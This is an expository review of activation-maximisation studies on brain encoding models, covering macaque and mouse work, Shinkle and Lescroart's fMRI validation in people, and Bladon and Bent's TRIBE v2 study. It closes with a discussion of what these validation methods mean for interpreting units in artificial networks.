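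In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo applied activation maximisation to encoding models that each used one layer of a network. When they showed the resulting images to macaques, the images drove the responses of neurons in V4, an area that responds to curves and fragments of shapes. Walker and colleagues did similar work that year on the primary visual cortex of mice. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) cites both studies as examples of optimised images that go beyond anything in nature.

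Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) extended the approach to people in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They fitted a model to fMRI recordings from people watching two hours of film clips. The model predicts each voxel's response from about 78,000 activations across 21 layers of InceptionV3.

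The image prior was the Fourier method with random crops, rotations and rescaling, without a TV penalty or blurring. The objective subtracted the average regression weights of the other voxels or regions. The pictures therefore emphasise what distinguishes a target from the rest of the visual brain, and may leave out features that excite the target and its neighbours equally.

For voxels in V2, an early visual area, the pictures showed patches of high contrast. A voxel in the upper part of V2 in the left hemisphere produced a patch at the lower right, and one in the lower part of V2 in the right hemisphere produced one at the upper left, as the known layout of the visual cortex predicts. The prior doesn't favour either corner, so the position must come from the encoding model. The dark background, however, may come from the starting image, which was black with a little noise.

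Pictures for voxels in face-selective areas contained eyes and mouths, and those for voxels in scene-selective areas contained buildings and streets. One group of voxels outside the standard regions also produced pictures of scenes, and its position matched that of a scene-selective area other researchers had recently discovered.

### Measured responses in people

Shinkle and Lescroart then made images for five whole regions and showed them to people in a scanner. In both of the people reported individually, four of the five regions responded more to the images made for them than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, but only in the fusiform face area (FFA) for the other. Ten tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about 0.5 significant results by chance on average, so these four are more than chance would explain.

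They also made images from the average predictions for one group of four people and showed them to four other people. In three of the five regions, including the FFA, the images had a significantly stronger effect on the region they were made for. These effects therefore do not depend on peculiarities of one person's brain or of the model fitted to it.

All these comparisons were between optimised images, so they do not show whether an ordinary photograph of a face would have excited the FFA more. They also do not test the prior. Shinkle and Lescroart used different colour settings and starting images for single voxels to make the pictures easier to interpret, and acknowledge that the effect of these changes on real brain responses is unknown.

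### The TRIBE v2 study

Bladon and Bent's May 2026 study is entirely computational. It uses TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain from the activations of a video network called V-JEPA 2. They optimised still images for seven regions, with five random starts per region. The objective was the average predicted response in the target region minus the average over the rest of the cortex.

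Their approach has a strong smoothness prior, although they contrast it with generative priors and call for a "prior-free probe". Their images are greyscale, and the program stores them as waves on a 64 by 64 grid before enlarging them to 256 by 256 pixels, which almost completely rules out patterns that repeat in fewer than 8 pixels. They also penalise the total energy of the waves, but as written this penalty treats all frequencies alike, so most of the smoothing probably comes from the coarse grid.

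| Region | Known selectivity | What the optimised images showed |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges at particular angles | Dense fields of small edges |
| V2 and V3 | Contours and textures over larger areas | Similar patterns, clearly larger in V3 |
| V4 | Curves, fragments of shapes, patches of colour | Organised curves, two to three times the scale of V1's |
| MT | Motion | Streaks like those in a photograph of something moving |
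| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses and mouths in varying arrangements |
| PPA | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines, not recognisable as scenes |

The settings were the same for every region, so the prior alone can't explain the differences between them. It can explain why some features are missing, since a greyscale image cannot show V4's response to colour, and V1 might respond most strongly to edges finer than the grid allows.

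The main image optimised for the FFA had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a line drawing. The study used only one photograph and one drawing, and no one has measured the FFA's real response to the optimised image.

Allowing colour raised the prediction only to 0.343 but covered the face with fine pink and teal texture. Bladon and Bent argue that this texture exploits the model, and that the greyscale score is a more faithful measure of the response to faces. The two scores are nearly equal, so they do not show how much the texture contributes. Blurring the colour image and recomputing the prediction would give a better estimate.

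Another of their tests supports the idea behind blur schedules, that the broad layout should form before the details. The FFA's selectivity was 3.59 when optimisation started at full resolution, and 13.33 when it started at 64 by 64 and moved to 128 and then 256. Selectivity is the target's activation divided by the average activation in the other regions. This ratio is fragile because positive and negative activations can cancel in that average. The main FFA image would score about 55 by this measure, even though it also excites the motion area MT.

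The clearest face came from a run that did not reach the highest activation, and Bladon and Bent used it in their main figure in place of one of the original results. They recommend choosing representative images by eye from several starts. This is reasonable for illustrating a known selectivity, such as the FFA's response to faces. For a region or unit whose role is unknown, choosing the most recognisable image could confirm what the researcher expected, so it is safer to show the image from every start with its activation.

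### What a confirmed response shows

The images made for the FFA excited it in a scanner, as the model predicted, but the visible eyes and mouths may not be the reason. The images also contain particular curves, contrasts and textures, any of which might contribute. To find out, researchers could blur the eyes and mouths in one copy of an image, blur an equally large area elsewhere in a second copy, and compare the responses. The same test takes seconds on an artificial unit and needs no scanner.

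This confirmation is less useful for artificial networks. An encoding model only approximates the brain, so an image can produce a high predicted response because of an error in the model and have no effect on a real neuron. A smoothness prior may help by keeping the image closer to those on which the model is accurate. In an artificial network, the program computes the unit's activation exactly, so measuring it again adds nothing.

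The closest equivalent to showing an image to new people is to test it on independently trained networks, as with adversarial examples. This is harder for a hidden unit than for a class output, because a hidden unit has no fixed counterpart in another network. The researcher would first have to find a similar unit, for example one that responds to the same photographs. If the image excites that unit too, its effect is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network, although both units may still be responding to something other than what a person sees in the image.
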